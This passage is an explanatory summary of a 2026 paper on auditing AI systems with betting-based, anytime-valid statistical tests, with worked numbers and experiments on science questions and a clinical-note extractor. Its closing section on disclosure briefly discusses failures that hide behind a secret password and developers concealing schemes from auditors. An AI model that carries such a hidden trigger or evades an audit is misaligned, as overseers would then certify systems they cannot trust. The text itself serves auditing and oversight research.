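When experts have to grade each answer by hand, an auditor may be able to test only 10 to 50 cases, so it makes sense to choose each case based on the earlier ones and stop when the result seems clear. But with ordinary significance tests, an auditor who keeps checking the result after each new case will eventually find a "significant" failure even in a sound model. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets.

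They define a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least a share ε of all inputs and on which the system's average score is below a threshold $q$. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the hypothesis that no such subgroup exists:

1. Choose a subgroup that seems likely to be a failure mode.
2. Draw a random case from it and grade the system's answer.
3. Multiply the money by the probability of that grade if the accuracy were some chosen value below $q$, divided by its probability if the accuracy were exactly $q$.
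4. Report a failure mode if the money reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable false-alarm rate. Otherwise, choose again.

When $q = 0.85$ and the auditor bets on an accuracy of 0.60, a wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.7, and a correct one multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.7. On average, the money stays the same if the true accuracy is 0.85 and shrinks if it is higher. In either case, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, however the auditor chooses cases and whenever they stop. If the true accuracy is 0.60, the money typically reaches 20 after about 16 cases.

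Passing a system is harder than failing it. The auditor sets a budget of $m$ cases for finding a failure mode, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the $m$-th case, because the next case might still reveal a failure mode. From the $m$-th case onwards, the auditor makes the opposite bet, which gains money when the system answers well. A pass means only that this search did not settle on a failure mode. It shows that no failure mode exists only in the limit of a large budget, and only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any that existed.

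The experiments show that whether a system passes an audit depends heavily on the auditor. In one, Zhou and colleagues used 448 difficult science questions and simulated a system that was weak in chemistry. An auditor that knew the weak subgroup typically proved the failure with 15 to 25 cases. An auditor that had to find the weakness needed more cases. It did best when it adjusted its bets to the failure rates it had seen and kept some betting money in reserve, so that early wrong guesses did not use it all up. Auditors that fixed their sampling plan in advance often passed systems that had a failure mode.

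Another audit examined a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human experts 88 percent of the time overall, but only 58 percent in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given their accuracy.

Failure modes made up at least 5 percent of inputs in all the experiments, whereas the code reviewer's 200 flaws make up 0.02 percent. The limit on false alarms would hold for a subgroup that small, though the auditor would still have to find it. Betting makes it easy to confirm a suspicion, but it doesn't shorten a search through billions of possible subgroups.

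### Disclosure

Someone who knows about a failure can save the auditor the search. If an insider lists the 200 sessions, checking every pair among them costs 199 dollars at a cent each, compared with five billion dollars for the whole log. If the failure depends on a secret password and the insider reveals it, the auditor needs only one query.

Cryptographers have tried to use the same imbalance. *Finding Hidden Cliques in Linear Time with High Probability* mentions a proposal to treat planting a clique as a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Whoever plants the clique already knows where it is, and this advantage over everyone else grows as the search gets harder.

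The insider can help without knowing everything. In the planted clique model, the auditor can find the rest of the group from 21 names, even if the insider chooses which names to give. A vague report can also be enough if it shows the auditor where to look, as the Philadelphia police could find the false murder tip in their own records once they knew about it.

An auditor can expose a false report with little work, but the absence of a report is hard to interpret. People who know about a failure may have reasons to hide it, and a failure that arose by accident in training may be unknown to everyone. Even when a developer discloses one scheme, there may be others, so after removing the 200 disclosed sessions from the log, the auditor must still search the remaining 999,800.
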